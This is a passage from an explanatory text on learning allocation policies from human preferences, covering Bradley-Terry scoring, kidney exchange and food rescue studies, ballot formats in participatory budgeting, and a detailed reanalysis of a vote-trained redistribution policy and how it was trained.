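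The most natural reading of such a vote is that the player chose the rule that paid them better. This is useful because players know how a rule affected them, and anyone designing a policy for them should want to know too. But preferring a rule out of self-interest is different from judging it fair, and a vote count doesn't distinguish between the two. A tail player who votes for a rule because it takes from the head player counts the same as a head player who votes for it because he thinks it is just.

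### Contributions as feedback

Each player cast one vote but made 20 decisions about how much to contribute under the two referees. Contributions therefore provide far more data than votes, and each one affects the player's earnings. But they don't measure which rule players prefer, because a contribution depends on what pays under the current rule, whatever the player thinks of the rule itself.

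A tail player in a (10, 2, 2, 2) group, for example, does best to contribute everything under the libertarian rule, but would end up with twice as many coins under equal division if everyone contributed fully. Such a player could contribute both coins every round and still vote against the libertarian rule. A designer who took high contributions as a sign of approval would wrongly conclude that the player favored it.

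Withholding is just as ambiguous. A head player in the same group who stops contributing under the liberal egalitarian rule may be protesting, may have noticed that contributing loses him money, or may have misunderstood the game. Tacchetti and colleagues note that people's preferences are private and that real decisions are often noisy or short-sighted, so a designer who infers preferences from behaviour needs some account of mistakes.

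### Turning comparisons into scores

Researchers can learn about people's values apart from their interests by asking people who gain nothing from the answer. They usually show two options and ask which is better, repeatedly. People disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier answers, so researchers need a model of the answers that allows for both kinds of disagreement.

The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a score s. The probability that a person prefers A to B is a logistic function of the difference between the scores:

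$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A's score is 1.44 higher than B's, the probability is 1/(1 + 0.237), or about 0.81. Only differences matter, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing. Some researchers write the model with positive scores $p = e^s$, which turns the formula into

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

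This form shows that the model assumes odds multiply. If people choose A over B at odds of 3 to 1, and B over C at 2 to 1, they must choose A over C at 6 to 1. Real answers may not follow this rule. If two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, the best-fitting scores are all equal, and the model predicts an even split on every pair.

A probability of 0.81 is also ambiguous. It could mean that 81 per cent of people always choose A and the rest always choose B, or that everyone picks A about four times in five. A single set of scores fitted to everyone's answers cannot distinguish these cases, although only the first is a disagreement between people. A high score also does not measure how much is at stake. If everyone always chooses A, the gap between A's and B's scores will be enormous, even if they only slightly prefer A.

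### Strangers choosing between kidney patients

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) applied the model to decisions about who gets a transplant. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors with other patients in the same position. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants. Several sets often tie, so the exchange needs a way to choose among them.

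The researchers first asked 100 people recruited online which patient characteristics an allocation policy should consider and which it should ignore. Age ranked first, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, although the instructions had given age as an example. Health-related behaviour and general health followed. The researchers used these three characteristics to create eight fictional patients. Each was 30 or 70 years old, drank alcohol once a month or five times a day before diagnosis, and was otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission.

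A further 289 people each saw all 28 pairs of patients and chose who in each pair should get a single kidney. They chose the young, healthy, light drinker in 94 per cent of that patient's comparisons, and the old, heavy drinker with a history of cancer in 6.4 per cent. In the Bradley-Terry fit, the top patient has a p of 1 and the runner-up, who differs only in having had cancer, has a p of 0.236. These values give the gap of 1.44 in the example above, which predicts that a randomly chosen respondent would favour the top patient about 81 per cent of the time.

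Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties, so their algorithm never gave up a transplant to help a preferred patient. In 20 simulations of five years each, the standard algorithm matched about 62 per cent of patients of every type. Theirs matched about the same share overall, but it matched the highest-scoring type nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring type. Almost all of the change affected pairs who were hard to match because the patient had blood type O or the donor had type AB.

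Those strangers received a dollar and spent an average of seven minutes on the whole survey, or at most 15 seconds per choice. They had no medical advice on matters such as the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) raises the same worry about an online survey of moral dilemmas, whose users may have been poorly informed or too hasty to answer consistently. Having no stake in the outcome removes one source of bias, but it also gives people less reason to think hard. Freedman and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept and don't recommend using their weights on real patients.

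The size of the scores mattered very little. Replacing 1, 0.236, 0.103 and so on with 1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on, which kept the order, led the algorithm to match almost the same patients. Because the algorithm effectively uses only the ranking, it treats a narrow preference like a strong one. For example, the scores predict that people would choose a 30-year-old heavy drinker over a 70-year-old light drinker, both otherwise healthy, 60 per cent of the time. When a tie comes down to those two, the algorithm picks the younger patient every time. A follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), attributes this to pooling all the respondents into one set of scores.

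### Stakeholders choosing between food charities

Giving each person their own model avoids pooling people's feedback. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) did this with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that sends surplus food from shops and canteens to charities. Its dispatchers chose the recipients by hand, and 20 per cent of the charities were getting 70 per cent of the donations.

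The study began with 23 participants: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteer drivers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. Each compared pairs of hypothetical recipients that differed in factors such as travel time, number of clients, local poverty and weeks since the last donation. They answered 40 to 50 questions in a one-hour session while thinking aloud, and 13 of them later answered another 50 to 100. The researchers fitted a separate scoring formula to each person's answers using the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which closely resembles Bradley-Terry but uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one.

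When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks the eligible charities, and a points system called the Borda count combines the rankings. The votes are weighted by role, as participants thought they should be. On average, participants gave 46 per cent of the influence to staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. Three people shared the staff's portion and eight shared the recipients', so one staff member's model carried about five times the weight of one recipient's. A human dispatcher makes the final choice from the top twelve charities.

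Lee and colleagues tested the system on 1,760 past donations. The Gini coefficient of donations across charities fell from 0.68 under the dispatchers to 0.42, and the share of donations going to the less favoured half of the charities rose from 5 to about 20 per cent. The median poverty rate in the areas served rose from 18.3 to 21.6 per cent, while the median trip shortened from 6.15 to 5.5 miles.

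Much of the gain in equality probably came from ending the dispatchers' habit of calling the same charities, since choosing recipients at random gave an even lower Gini coefficient (0.32). The shift towards poorer areas is clearer evidence of the stakeholders' preferences, because random choice would not have produced it. The test was a simulation that applied only some of the constraints dispatchers work under, so trips might not be shorter in practice.

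These participants are harder to sort into people with interests and people with values than the players in the allocation game. Volunteers have an obvious interest in short trips, and the staff assumed they would put travel time first. Some did, but others gave equal weight to the recipients' needs, and it was the staff who weighted travel time and the date of the last donation most heavily. The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues relied on the charities' employees to represent them, partly because 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for these clients.

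The idea of letting personal models vote has come up again since the project ended. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026), which studies AI systems assembled from components that different people contribute, suggests that each component could rank the options in a decision and a Borda count could combine the rankings. It also suggests weighting votes by how much each component contributes, whereas the food study weighted them by role. This is still only a proposal, since the researchers ran their own systems centrally.

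### How the question changes the answer

The food study also tested whether people's comparisons match the principles they would write down. Fifteen participants built a second model by hand, assigning points to each factor, and then answered 50 new comparisons. For the 14 with published results, the model learned from comparisons predicted 83 per cent of the new answers on average, and the handwritten rules predicted 78 per cent. The learned models' accuracy ranged from 56 per cent, barely better than guessing, to 94 per cent. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* had earlier described the project's models as roughly 90 per cent accurate, which fits the best of them.

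Five of the 15 participants preferred their handwritten rules. One of them, who worked for a recipient organisation, chose his rules even though they predicted only 76 per cent of his answers and his learned model predicted 90 per cent. He thought that policy should follow from principles and did not trust his own case-by-case choices, so the model's accuracy in predicting those choices was not a reason for him to prefer it.

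One staff member's comparisons reminded her of daily operations, and the model learned from them favoured short travel times, while the model she built by writing rules favoured charities in poor areas. She eventually chose the learned model as more practical, but either could have gone into the algorithm as her preference. A volunteer found that he had favoured large charities in some comparisons and small ones in others. Writing a rule led him to decide that size shouldn't matter, so the exercise seems to have helped form the preference it was meant to measure.

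Larger experiments with budget ballots have found similar effects. In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which public projects a city should fund from a fixed sum. A k-approval ballot lets each voter pick up to k projects, whatever they cost, while a knapsack ballot lets them pick any number of projects whose total cost fits the budget. *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* (Goel et al., 2019) compared the two using votes from Boston, Cambridge, Vallejo and New York City. Knapsack ballots favoured cheaper projects, probably because they draw voters' attention to cost.

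A voter with the same preferences can choose different projects on a 2-approval ballot and a knapsack ballot. Suppose the budget is 100,000 dollars, and she likes an 80,000-dollar library renovation best and each of four 25,000-dollar street repairs a little less. On the 2-approval ballot, she picks the library and one repair. On the knapsack ballot, her choices must fit the budget, and the library would leave too little for any repair, so she may well choose all four repairs instead.

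Goel and his co-authors argue that the knapsack ballot better reflects voters' collective preferences, but they measured those preferences by value for money, which suits a ballot designed to make people think about cost. Later experiments have given different results. In one, more than 1,200 voters allocated resources for a desert island, and k-approval was both easy to use and efficient, although voters did not perceive it as efficient.

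The ballot format can affect how selfish voters appear. In a 2024 experiment by Joshua Yang and colleagues, 180 students in Zurich judged the same projects on six kinds of ballot. When they could approve as many projects as they liked, they spread their votes beyond their immediate self-interest, and the resulting ranking of projects differed significantly from those on the other five ballots. The students may have been generous, or they may have had no reason to be choosy when approvals were unlimited. They rated the unlimited-approval ballot the easiest to use and the least expressive.

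How much the ballot format matters depends on how the ballots are used to choose projects. Roy Fairstein and two co-authors ran four mock budget votes with 1,800 online participants in 2023. When they funded the most popular projects in turn until the money ran out, the results varied greatly with the ballot format and the number of voters. When they instead used a method that gives each voter an equal share of the budget to spend on projects they support, the format hardly mattered, and the results stayed stable even when only a quarter to a half of the voters took part.

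## How a policy is trained to win votes

Four people who play for half an hour produce four votes. A neural network that learns by trial and error needs millions, so Koster and colleagues trained their policy on simulated people, and used real people to build the simulation and to test the result. Their 2022 method is a loop:

1. Collect games that groups of people play under a variety of policies.
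2. Train virtual players, which are neural networks that imitate how people contribute, and give them a formula for voting.
3. Train the allocation policy to win the virtual players' votes against a rival policy.
4. Freeze the policy and let new people choose between it and a rival.
5. Add the new games to the data and start again.

The policy that came out of the loop is the Human Centred Redistribution Mechanism (HCRM), or the vote-trained policy for short.

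The third step ran for 10,000 updates of 1,024 simulated games each, or about 10 million games in total. The human training data contained 4,809 blocks, where a block is ten rounds that one group plays under one policy. There were therefore about 2,000 simulated games for every real one.

Virtual players can only imitate people who played under existing policies, but the third step is a search for a new one. Tacchetti and colleagues call this a paradox, because finding a good policy requires good models of people, which in turn require data from people who have played under a good policy. The fifth step reduces this problem but does not remove it. The 4,809 blocks already included games under earlier versions of the vote-trained policy. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), which concerns a resource that can run out, the researchers retrained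 their virtual players on data from 453 more groups, some of whose games were played under high-performing policies.

### Virtual players

After each round, people see what all four players contributed and received. A virtual player gets the same information as 16 numbers: each player's endowment, contribution, relative contribution and payout. These pass through a layer of 64 units into a small recurrent network, which carries forward a summary of earlier rounds so that the virtual player can model people who respond to more than the last round.

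The output is a set of 11 probabilities, one for each contribution from 0 to 10 coins. Amounts above the player's endowment get a probability of zero, so a player with 4 coins chooses among five options. During a simulated game, the computer draws the contribution at random according to these probabilities. Two virtual players in the same position may therefore contribute different amounts, as two people might.

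Training adjusts the network to assign high probability to the contributions people actually made. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual contribution. If a person paid in 5 coins and the network had assigned that a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69. At a probability of 0.1, it is 2.30. The network only imitates players and assumes nothing about what they want, whereas the simulated workers in the AI Economist were trained to maximize a utility function that the researchers had written.

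Of the 4,809 blocks, 1,271 had endowments of (10, 5, 4, 3), about 1,300 had random endowments, and 966 had equal endowments, according to the preprint by Koster and colleagues. Only 648 had one of the unequal distributions that the researchers later used to test the policy: 326 with (10, 4, 4, 4) and 322 with (10, 2, 2, 2). To see how well the virtual players performed with the other distributions, the researchers collected 288 more blocks from 384 new people, including games with tail endowments of 6 and 8. They also used these blocks to choose the network's size and other settings, so the blocks are not a fully independent test.

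A bot that contributed at random replaced any player who twice took too long to respond. Koster and colleagues describe this as happening in a handful of games, but by their own count only 2,491 of the 4,809 blocks had four people throughout. They left the bots' choices out of the training, although the people still in those games had spent part of the time reacting to random contributions.

A virtual player also has no fixed character, so the network can tell a generous player from a stingy one only by their contributions so far. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* instead uses a component that infers each agent's hidden traits and a planner that trains on the resulting model.

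### How virtual players vote

Koster and colleagues did not train a network to vote. In their pilot games, payout divided by endowment had predicted people's votes best, so they used a formula. Let $R_A$ be a player's payout divided by endowment, added up over the ten rounds under policy A, and $R_B$ the same sum under policy B. The probability that the player votes for A is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.4\,(R_A - R_B)}}$$

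Suppose a tail player with 4 coins a round gets 60 coins from the fund over ten rounds under A and 56 under B. Then $R_A$ is 15, $R_B$ is 14, and the probability of a vote for A is 0.80. With the same 4-coin difference, the probability would be 0.64 for a head player with 10 coins a round and 0.94 for a tail player with 2.

The formula therefore weights people's coins, much as the product of equality and productivity does. When a vote is evenly balanced, one more coin over the whole game raises the chance of winning it by about 17 percentage points for a player with 2 coins a round and by 3.5 points for a player with 10. The weights also shrink as a vote becomes safer. If a player is already 94 per cent likely to vote for A, another coin can raise that chance only slightly, so a policy in training gains more by paying someone who is undecided. These weights, unlike the AI Economist's, are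 based partly on how people voted, but the researchers still chose to use this formula.

The formula counts payouts but leaves out the coins that players keep, so it can favor one policy even when a player earns the same under both. Suppose a head player keeps all 10 coins every round under A and gets no payout, while under B he pays in all 10 and gets 10 back. His earnings are the same, but $R_A$ is 0 and $R_B$ is 10, so the formula gives him less than a one-in-a-million chance of voting for A. In training, a policy could win votes only with coins that had passed through the fund, which probably pushed it to encourage contributions more strongly than the players' own earnings would have justified.

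The value of 1.4 seems to matter less. Koster and colleagues report that a wide range of slopes led to similar policies.

### The policy network

The allocation policy is a separate network. It takes 12 numbers as input, which are the four endowments, four contributions and four relative contributions for the current round, and outputs the four shares.

It is a graph network, which treats the players as four points with arrows running between every pair. For each arrow, a small function combines the numbers of the two players it connects. For each player, a second function combines the sum of the incoming arrows with the player's own numbers, and a third summarises the whole group. A second network of the same kind repeats the process and ends with one score $z_i$ for each player. The shares are

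$$\text{share}_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The shares are always positive, though they can be tiny, and they add up to 1, as the game requires. For example, scores of 2, 1, 1 and 1 give shares of about 0.48, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.17. Because the policy must pay out the whole fund, it can penalise low contributions only relative to other players' contributions. If four players with equal endowments each contribute one coin, they each get 1.6 coins back.

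The policy applies the same functions to every player and every arrow in the graph, so swapping two players only swaps their shares. Koster and colleagues wanted to rule out policies such as never paying player 2. This restriction guarantees that two tail players who contribute the same amount get the same payout. The policy can still take wealth into account, because its inputs include endowments, which identify the head player in an unequal group.

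The researchers also gave the policy no memory of earlier rounds. They did this partly so that people could inspect the policy: a single surface, averaged over the tail players, shows the head player's share for every combination of contributions. They also wanted to protect privacy, since a policy without memory cannot build up a record of anyone's behaviour.

The drawback is that a player who keeps everything for nine rounds and contributes everything in the tenth gets the same share in that round as one who contributed everything throughout, if the other players' contributions are the same. Koster and colleagues say they restricted the network deliberately. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* reports a newer way to get a readable policy, in which the researchers first trained a graph network and then distilled what it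 had learned into simple allocation rules.

### Following a vote back to the shares

For each update, the computer simulates 512 games under the policy in training and 512 under its rival. It then pairs the games and calculates the probability of each of 2,048 votes. The tail players have 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 10 coins, a wider range than in the tests, which helped to avoid overfitting.

The objective, J, is the expected number of votes out of four, regardless of who casts them. A policy with a 0.8 chance of winning each of the three tail players' votes and a 0.1 chance of winning the head player's scores 2.5, the same as a policy with a 0.625 chance of winning each vote.

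To raise J, the training algorithm needs its gradient, which measures how J would respond to a small change in each of the policy network's weights. The weights affect votes in two ways. First, they directly affect the shares, which determine who gets the coins already in the fund, and these payouts determine votes. Each of these steps is smooth, so it can be differentiated with ordinary calculus. Second, the weights affect players' behaviour, because payouts in one round change what players contribute in the next, and so how much there is to divide.

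Ordinary differentiation misses this second route, in which payouts affect contributions, because virtual players contribute whole coins. A slightly higher payout might raise the probability of drawing 5 coins instead of 4, but it doesn't change a 4 that the computer has already drawn. A policy trained with ordinary differentiation would therefore treat contributions as fixed. It would learn to shift coins towards the three tail players, who have three votes, without taking into account that the head player stops contributing as a result.

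The remedy comes from Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, who worked out how to differentiate through a calculation that mixes smooth steps with random draws. Koster and colleagues apply their method with the surrogate objective

$$S = J + \text{stop}(J) \times \sum_{i}\sum_{t=2}^{10} \log p\big(\text{stop}(c_i^t)\big)$$

Here $c_i^t$ is what player i paid in during round t, and p is the probability that the virtual player gave to that amount. The stop operator tells the computer to treat a quantity as a constant when it differentiates. The value of S has no meaning of its own. What matters is its gradient:

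$$\nabla S = \nabla J + J \sum_{i}\sum_{t=2}^{10} \nabla \log p(c_i^t)$$

The first term covers the direct route. The second term makes contributions from games that won many votes more likely, to the extent that the policy can influence them through payouts. The sum starts at round 2 because players make their first contribution before the policy has paid anyone.

A small example shows that the second term gives the right answer. Suppose a virtual player pays in one coin with probability 0.4 and otherwise pays in nothing. The policy wins 2.5 votes on average if the player pays and 1.5 if not. Suppose also that increasing one of the policy's weights raises this probability at a rate of 0.1. Expected votes should then rise at a rate of 0.1 × (2.5 − 1.5) = 0.1.

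Each game produces only one of the two outcomes. If the player pays, the second term is 2.5 × 0.1/0.4, which is 0.625. If not, it is 1.5 × (−0.1/0.6), or −0.25. Over many games, the average is 0.4 × 0.625 − 0.6 × 0.25, which gives the correct value of 0.1.

The estimate is right on average but noisy in single games. Koster and colleagues reduce the noise by subtracting the average of J in each batch of games. In the example that average is 1.9, so the two values become 0.15 and 0.07. Their mean is still 0.1, but they are now much closer to it. Schulman and colleagues explain that the noise in this kind of estimate tends to grow with the number of random draws. The policy can influence 36 draws in each game, which is a good reason to use ordinary calculus for everything else.

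The stop around J prevents a different error, an extra term that would otherwise appear when differentiating the product. *DiCE* (2018) points out that this term, the log-probability times the gradient of J, does not belong in the correct formula.

Virtual players supply games for training, and they also let the algorithm calculate exactly how a player's probabilities shift when a payout changes, which nobody can do for a real person. The policy learns from these predicted responses, but training the virtual players to imitate people does not directly check them. A network can predict contributions well because people tend to repeat themselves, and still be wrong about how they would respond to a different payout.

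### Choosing the rival

Each vote is between two policies, so the researchers had to choose a second policy before they could calculate J. They wanted the strongest opponent and looked for it in the family of rules described earlier, which has parameters w and v. Virtual players voted on every pairing of nine rules, with w and v each set to 0, ½ or 1. The table gives some of the vote shares from the preprint, each for the rule named at the start of its row.

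| Rule | Against w = 0, v = 0 | Against w = ½, v = ½ | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = ½, v = ½ | 58.6% | 50.0% | 45.3% | 42.5% |
| Libertarian (w = 1, v = 0) | 62.7% | 54.7% | 50.0% | 46.7% |
| Halfway (w = 1, v = ½) | 65.3% | 57.2% | 52.5% | 49.4% |
| Liberal egalitarian (w = 1, v = 1) | 65.3% | 57.5% | 53.3% | 50.0% |

The liberal egalitarian rule did best, or tied for best, against each of the nine rules, so it became the rival. Most of its advantage came from w, which ties players' payouts to their own contributions. Whether the rule counted coins or fractions of the endowment mattered less. That choice was worth 3.3 points above an even split of the vote against the libertarian rule, and almost nothing when w was 0 or ½. The halfway rule did only slightly worse than the liberal egalitarian rule.

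The tournament's published table has nine rules, none with w = ¼, so it leaves out strict egalitarian division. It also leaves out the rule with w = 0.65, which perfectly selfish tail players would prefer to all three named rules.

Training against a single rival pushes the policy towards winning virtual votes from that rival. The policy may not find the best way to do so, because the algorithm improves it in small steps and can stop where no small step helps. In simulation the policy won narrowly, with between 51.0 and 51.9 per cent of virtual votes, depending on the endowments. This lead was probably not just noise. With equal endowments, the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules are the same, and the policy's simulated shares against them were 52.1 and 51.9 per cent, which suggests that chance accounts for only a few tenths of a point.

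In simulation, the policy also did well against rules it had not trained on, winning 60.5 to 67.5 per cent of votes against strict egalitarian division and 52.1 to 60.6 per cent against the libertarian rule. This was likely but not certain, because majority preferences can run in a circle, so a policy can beat the strongest known rule and still lose to another. Koster and colleagues found no such cycle among their nine rules, but adding another rule could create one. *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) trained each policy against a copy of itself instead of a fixed rival.

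### The same recipe in language models

Developers fine-tune language models on human preferences in a similar way. In the usual version, which *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) sets out, they first train the model on good examples. They then fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers and use its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early version of the idea, collected comparisons, fitted the reward model and trained the policy at the same time. A vote on an allocation policy takes two full games and four people, so Koster and colleagues had to work in rounds.

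The two methods share a plan and a formula, the Bradley-Terry model. Koster and colleagues used it for the virtual players' votes, with 1.4 times the summed relative payout as the score. They wrote this score in one line and used a network to predict what people would do. For a language model, by contrast, the hard part is predicting which answer people will prefer, and a large network learns the score.

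They needed that network because people react to an allocation policy. Work on language models commonly treats each case as a single prompt and answer, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does. This simplifies real conversations, where the answer affects what the person writes next, but the person judging two answers is at least comparing responses to the same prompt. In the allocation game, the policy helps determine how much there is to divide. With endowments of (10, 4, 4, 4), a tail player who gets a quarter of the fund receives 8.8 coins when everyone pays in everything. If the policy raises each tail player's share to a third and the head player stops paying, each tail player receives only 6.4.

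Language-model training also usually includes a penalty that grows as the model's answers drift from those of a reference model, because a reward model is most reliable near the answers it learned from. The objective S has no such penalty, so it did not keep the vote-trained policy close to policies that people had played under. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that the policy's payouts could fall outside the human data, where the virtual players had to generalise. The fourth step checked this by having new people vote.

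Some developers now skip the reward model. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes one popular method, direct preference optimisation, which fits the language model directly to people's comparisons. This would save little work in the allocation game, where the voting formula is the easy part, because the designer would still have to predict what people will contribute under an untried policy.

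## What the vote-trained policy did and how people voted

In simulation, where a formula generated the votes, the vote-trained policy narrowly beat the liberal egalitarian rule and beat the other two rules by more. In Experiment 2, Koster and colleagues froze the policy and let new people choose between it and each of the three rules.

### The test

As before, each group of four played a tutorial game and then ten rounds under each of two referees, before voting for the one they would play under again for money. Here the referees were the vote-trained policy and one of the rules, and their order varied between groups. The players came from the UK and the US, and nobody told them that one referee was a neural network.

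After every round with a referee, the screen showed an equal split, labelled as the original earnings, next to the payouts after the referee had changed them. A strict egalitarian referee therefore seemed to do nothing, and players under any other referee could see what they had gained or lost compared with an equal share. Koster and colleagues worried that starting from equal division might have influenced the results, so they ran extra games that added a block under the libertarian rule after the tutorial. They say that people played almost identically and still preferred the policy in the conditions they checked, but they do not report the figures.

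### The votes

The policy won a majority of the votes against each of the three rules. This table gives its votes for each set of endowments, as reported in the supplement to the preprint by Koster and colleagues.

| Endowments | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, 2, 2) | 84 of 148 (56.8%) | 92 of 148 (62.2%) | 162 of 372 (43.5%) |
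| (10, 4, 4, 4) | 121 of 172 (70.3%) | 96 of 144 (66.7%) | 172 of 332 (51.8%) |
| (10, 6, 6, 6) | 93 of 148 (62.8%) | 91 of 156 (58.3%) | 191 of 328 (58.2%) |
| (10, 8, 8, 8) | 99 of 144 (68.8%) | 92 of 160 (57.5%) | 186 of 364 (51.1%) |
| (10, 10, 10, 10) | 116 of 164 (70.7%) | 79 of 132 (59.8%) | 240 of 372 (64.5%) |
| All | 513 of 776 (66.1%) | 450 of 740 (60.8%) | 951 of 1,768 (53.8%) |

The published text differs from these counts in three places, none of which changes the overall winner. It gives the policy 951 of 1,744 votes (54.5 per cent) against the liberal egalitarian rule, but the five rows add up to 1,768. It puts the policy's share against strict egalitarian division between 56.0 and 67.0 per cent, while the rows run from 56.8 to 70.7. Its figure of 2,508 participants covers only the last two columns. Including the first column brings the total to 3,284 voters, which fits the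 paper's total of 4,776 people for its first three experiments.

Four people in the same game may vote alike because of something that happened in it, so the researchers did not treat the votes as independent. They randomly flipped the votes of whole groups 10,000 times and counted how often the policy got as many votes as it had actually won. The published P value is below 0.001 for each of the three rules.

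The policy also won more votes than either strict egalitarian or libertarian division under every set of endowments. But its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule came mostly from groups with equal endowments, which accounted for 54 of the 67 votes it won beyond half of the 1,768. Across the four unequal conditions, it won 711 of 1,396 votes, or 50.9 per cent, which is effectively a tie.

With equal endowments, the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules both divide in proportion to contributions, so the two bottom cells can be added together. The policy won 319 of the 504 votes against this rule, or 63.3 per cent. Its clearest win over its strongest rival therefore came in games with no initial inequality to correct.

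The virtual players' votes for the policy against the liberal egalitarian rule roughly matched the real average but showed almost none of the real variation across endowments. The policy's simulated vote share stayed between 51.0 and 51.9 per cent, while its real share ranged from 43.5 to 64.5 per cent.

### The most unequal groups

The policy lost the vote in only one cell, (10, 2, 2, 2) against the liberal egalitarian rule. In their main text, Koster and colleagues discuss this cell only after pooling it with (10, 4, 4, 4), which gives 334 of 704 votes (47.4 per cent) and no reliable difference (P = 0.897). They conclude that the liberal egalitarian rule was an equally good alternative under the highest inequality.

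The paper's one-tailed test could not have shown that the rival policy was better, because it measured only how often chance would give the vote-trained policy a share of the votes at least as high as the one observed. When the vote-trained policy gets less than half the votes, chance would usually give it at least that share, and would almost always do so if the policy lost by a landslide. The preprint gives P = 0.19 for the same votes, which is about what a two-tailed test would produce.

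Pooling also raises the low figure by averaging it with a higher one. A rough calculation for (10, 2, 2, 2) alone suggests that the rival probably won. Chance would produce a result this far from half, in either direction, about 1.5 per cent of the time if the 372 votes were independent, and about 20 per cent of the time if every group had voted as a bloc. The published P value for the pooled votes is close to what independent votes would give, so 1.5 per cent is probably closer to the truth. Some caution is still in order, because this is one of fifteen cells and was picked because it is the lowest.

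Koster and colleagues say in the preprint, when explaining why a later experiment left out these endowments, that simulations show the liberal egalitarian rule to be optimal under them. That is hard to reconcile with the 51.3 per cent that their virtual players gave the policy in the same condition, but it agrees with how people voted.

Tacchetti and colleagues, three of whom led or co-led the original study, later wrote that the policy received more votes than a range of baselines. That is true of the vote totals, but the simple rule would have been the better choice for a group with one rich member and three very poor ones.

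### What the policy had learned

Koster and colleagues' plots of the head player's share show a broadly liberal egalitarian policy, because shares follow the fraction of their endowment that players give. But a player who gives less than about half of their endowment gets almost nothing back, whereas the liberal egalitarian rule would pay a reduced share.

The network contains no formula for this, but a simple rule with the same shape helps to show the incentives. Suppose players earn credit only for the part of their relative contribution above one half, and the fund is divided in proportion to credit:

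$$m_i = \max\left(0,\ \rho_i - \tfrac12\right), \qquad y_i = rC\,\frac{m_i}{\sum_j m_j}$$

The next table uses endowments of (10, 4, 4, 4). One player chooses how much to give while the other three give everything. Each entry is that player's return for the round.

| Player and contribution | Strict egalitarian | Liberal egalitarian | Threshold sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail player gives 0 | 11.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
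| Tail player gives 2 | 10.0 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Tail player gives 4 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Head player gives 0 | 14.8 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Head player gives 5 | 11.8 | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| Head player gives 10 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

Under equal division, a tail player gets 11.2 coins for giving nothing and 8.8 for giving everything, which rewards free riding. Both of the other rules remove that incentive. The threshold also penalizes partial contributions. A tail player who gives 2 coins would receive 4.6 from the fund under the liberal egalitarian rule, but nothing under the sketch.

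Tacchetti and colleagues note that in many experiments, players will spend their own money to punish those who don't cooperate. In this game, the policy penalizes low contributors instead, and the coins it withholds from them go to the players who contributed more, since it must pay out the whole fund.

The threshold cannot be a fixed level, because a player's payout depends on how their effort compares with everyone else's. The preprint describes the result as a strong incentive for head and tail players to compete to contribute more.

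Counting contributions as fractions of endowments compensates players who start with less, as the liberal egalitarian rule does. If every player in the example contributes their whole endowment, each tail player ends with 2.4 coins more than under the libertarian rule, and the extra coins come from the head player's share. The real network also takes the endowments themselves as input, so unlike the sketch, it does not have to divide a full fund exactly equally.

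The sketch suggests a reason for the uneven votes. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, a head player who gives half his coins ends up with 8.9, and he would end up with nearly the same by giving all of them. Under the threshold he ends up with only 5 and would do better by giving either everything or nothing. Giving nothing leaves him with the most when tail endowments are 4, while giving everything does when they are 6 or more. A threshold should therefore lead hesitant head players to stop contributing in very unequal groups and to contribute more in more equal ones. The policy's loss at (10, 2, 2, 2) and its wins at (10, 6, 6, 6) and with equal endowments fit this account. The near-ties at tail endowments of 4 and 8 fit less well, and a proper test would compare what head players gave under the two referees in each condition.

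With equal endowments, rich and poor have no conflict, and dividing in proportion to contributions already makes it profitable to give everything. But players have to discover this by trying. Tacchetti and colleagues report that the policy overcompensated people who gave more, and presume that this helped players learn the best strategy sooner. In the sketch, if the others give all 10 coins, a player who raises their contribution from 5 to 10 raises their return from 5 to 16. Under proportional division, the return rises from 13 to 16, and this smaller gain is easier to miss in ten rounds.

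Koster and colleagues conclude more broadly that people facing social dilemmas prefer mechanisms that sanction free riders. The participants' votes support this over equal division, which has no sanction. The votes are weaker evidence about the threshold itself, because the liberal egalitarian rule also pays nothing to a player who gives nothing, and people in unequal groups liked it about as much as the vote-trained policy.

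### Productivity and equality

The researchers plotted each game's surplus against the inequality of its final returns, measured by the Gini coefficient. A good policy should produce high surplus and low inequality. They report that the vote-trained policy achieved a more favourable trade-off between the two than its rivals.

The three rules leave room for such a policy because libertarian division preserves the initial inequality, equal division discourages contributions, and the liberal egalitarian rule reaches its best result only when the head player contributes. If the vote-trained policy divides a full fund about equally, its best case is the same as the liberal egalitarian rule's, so how it compares depends mostly on how many head players it can keep contributing.

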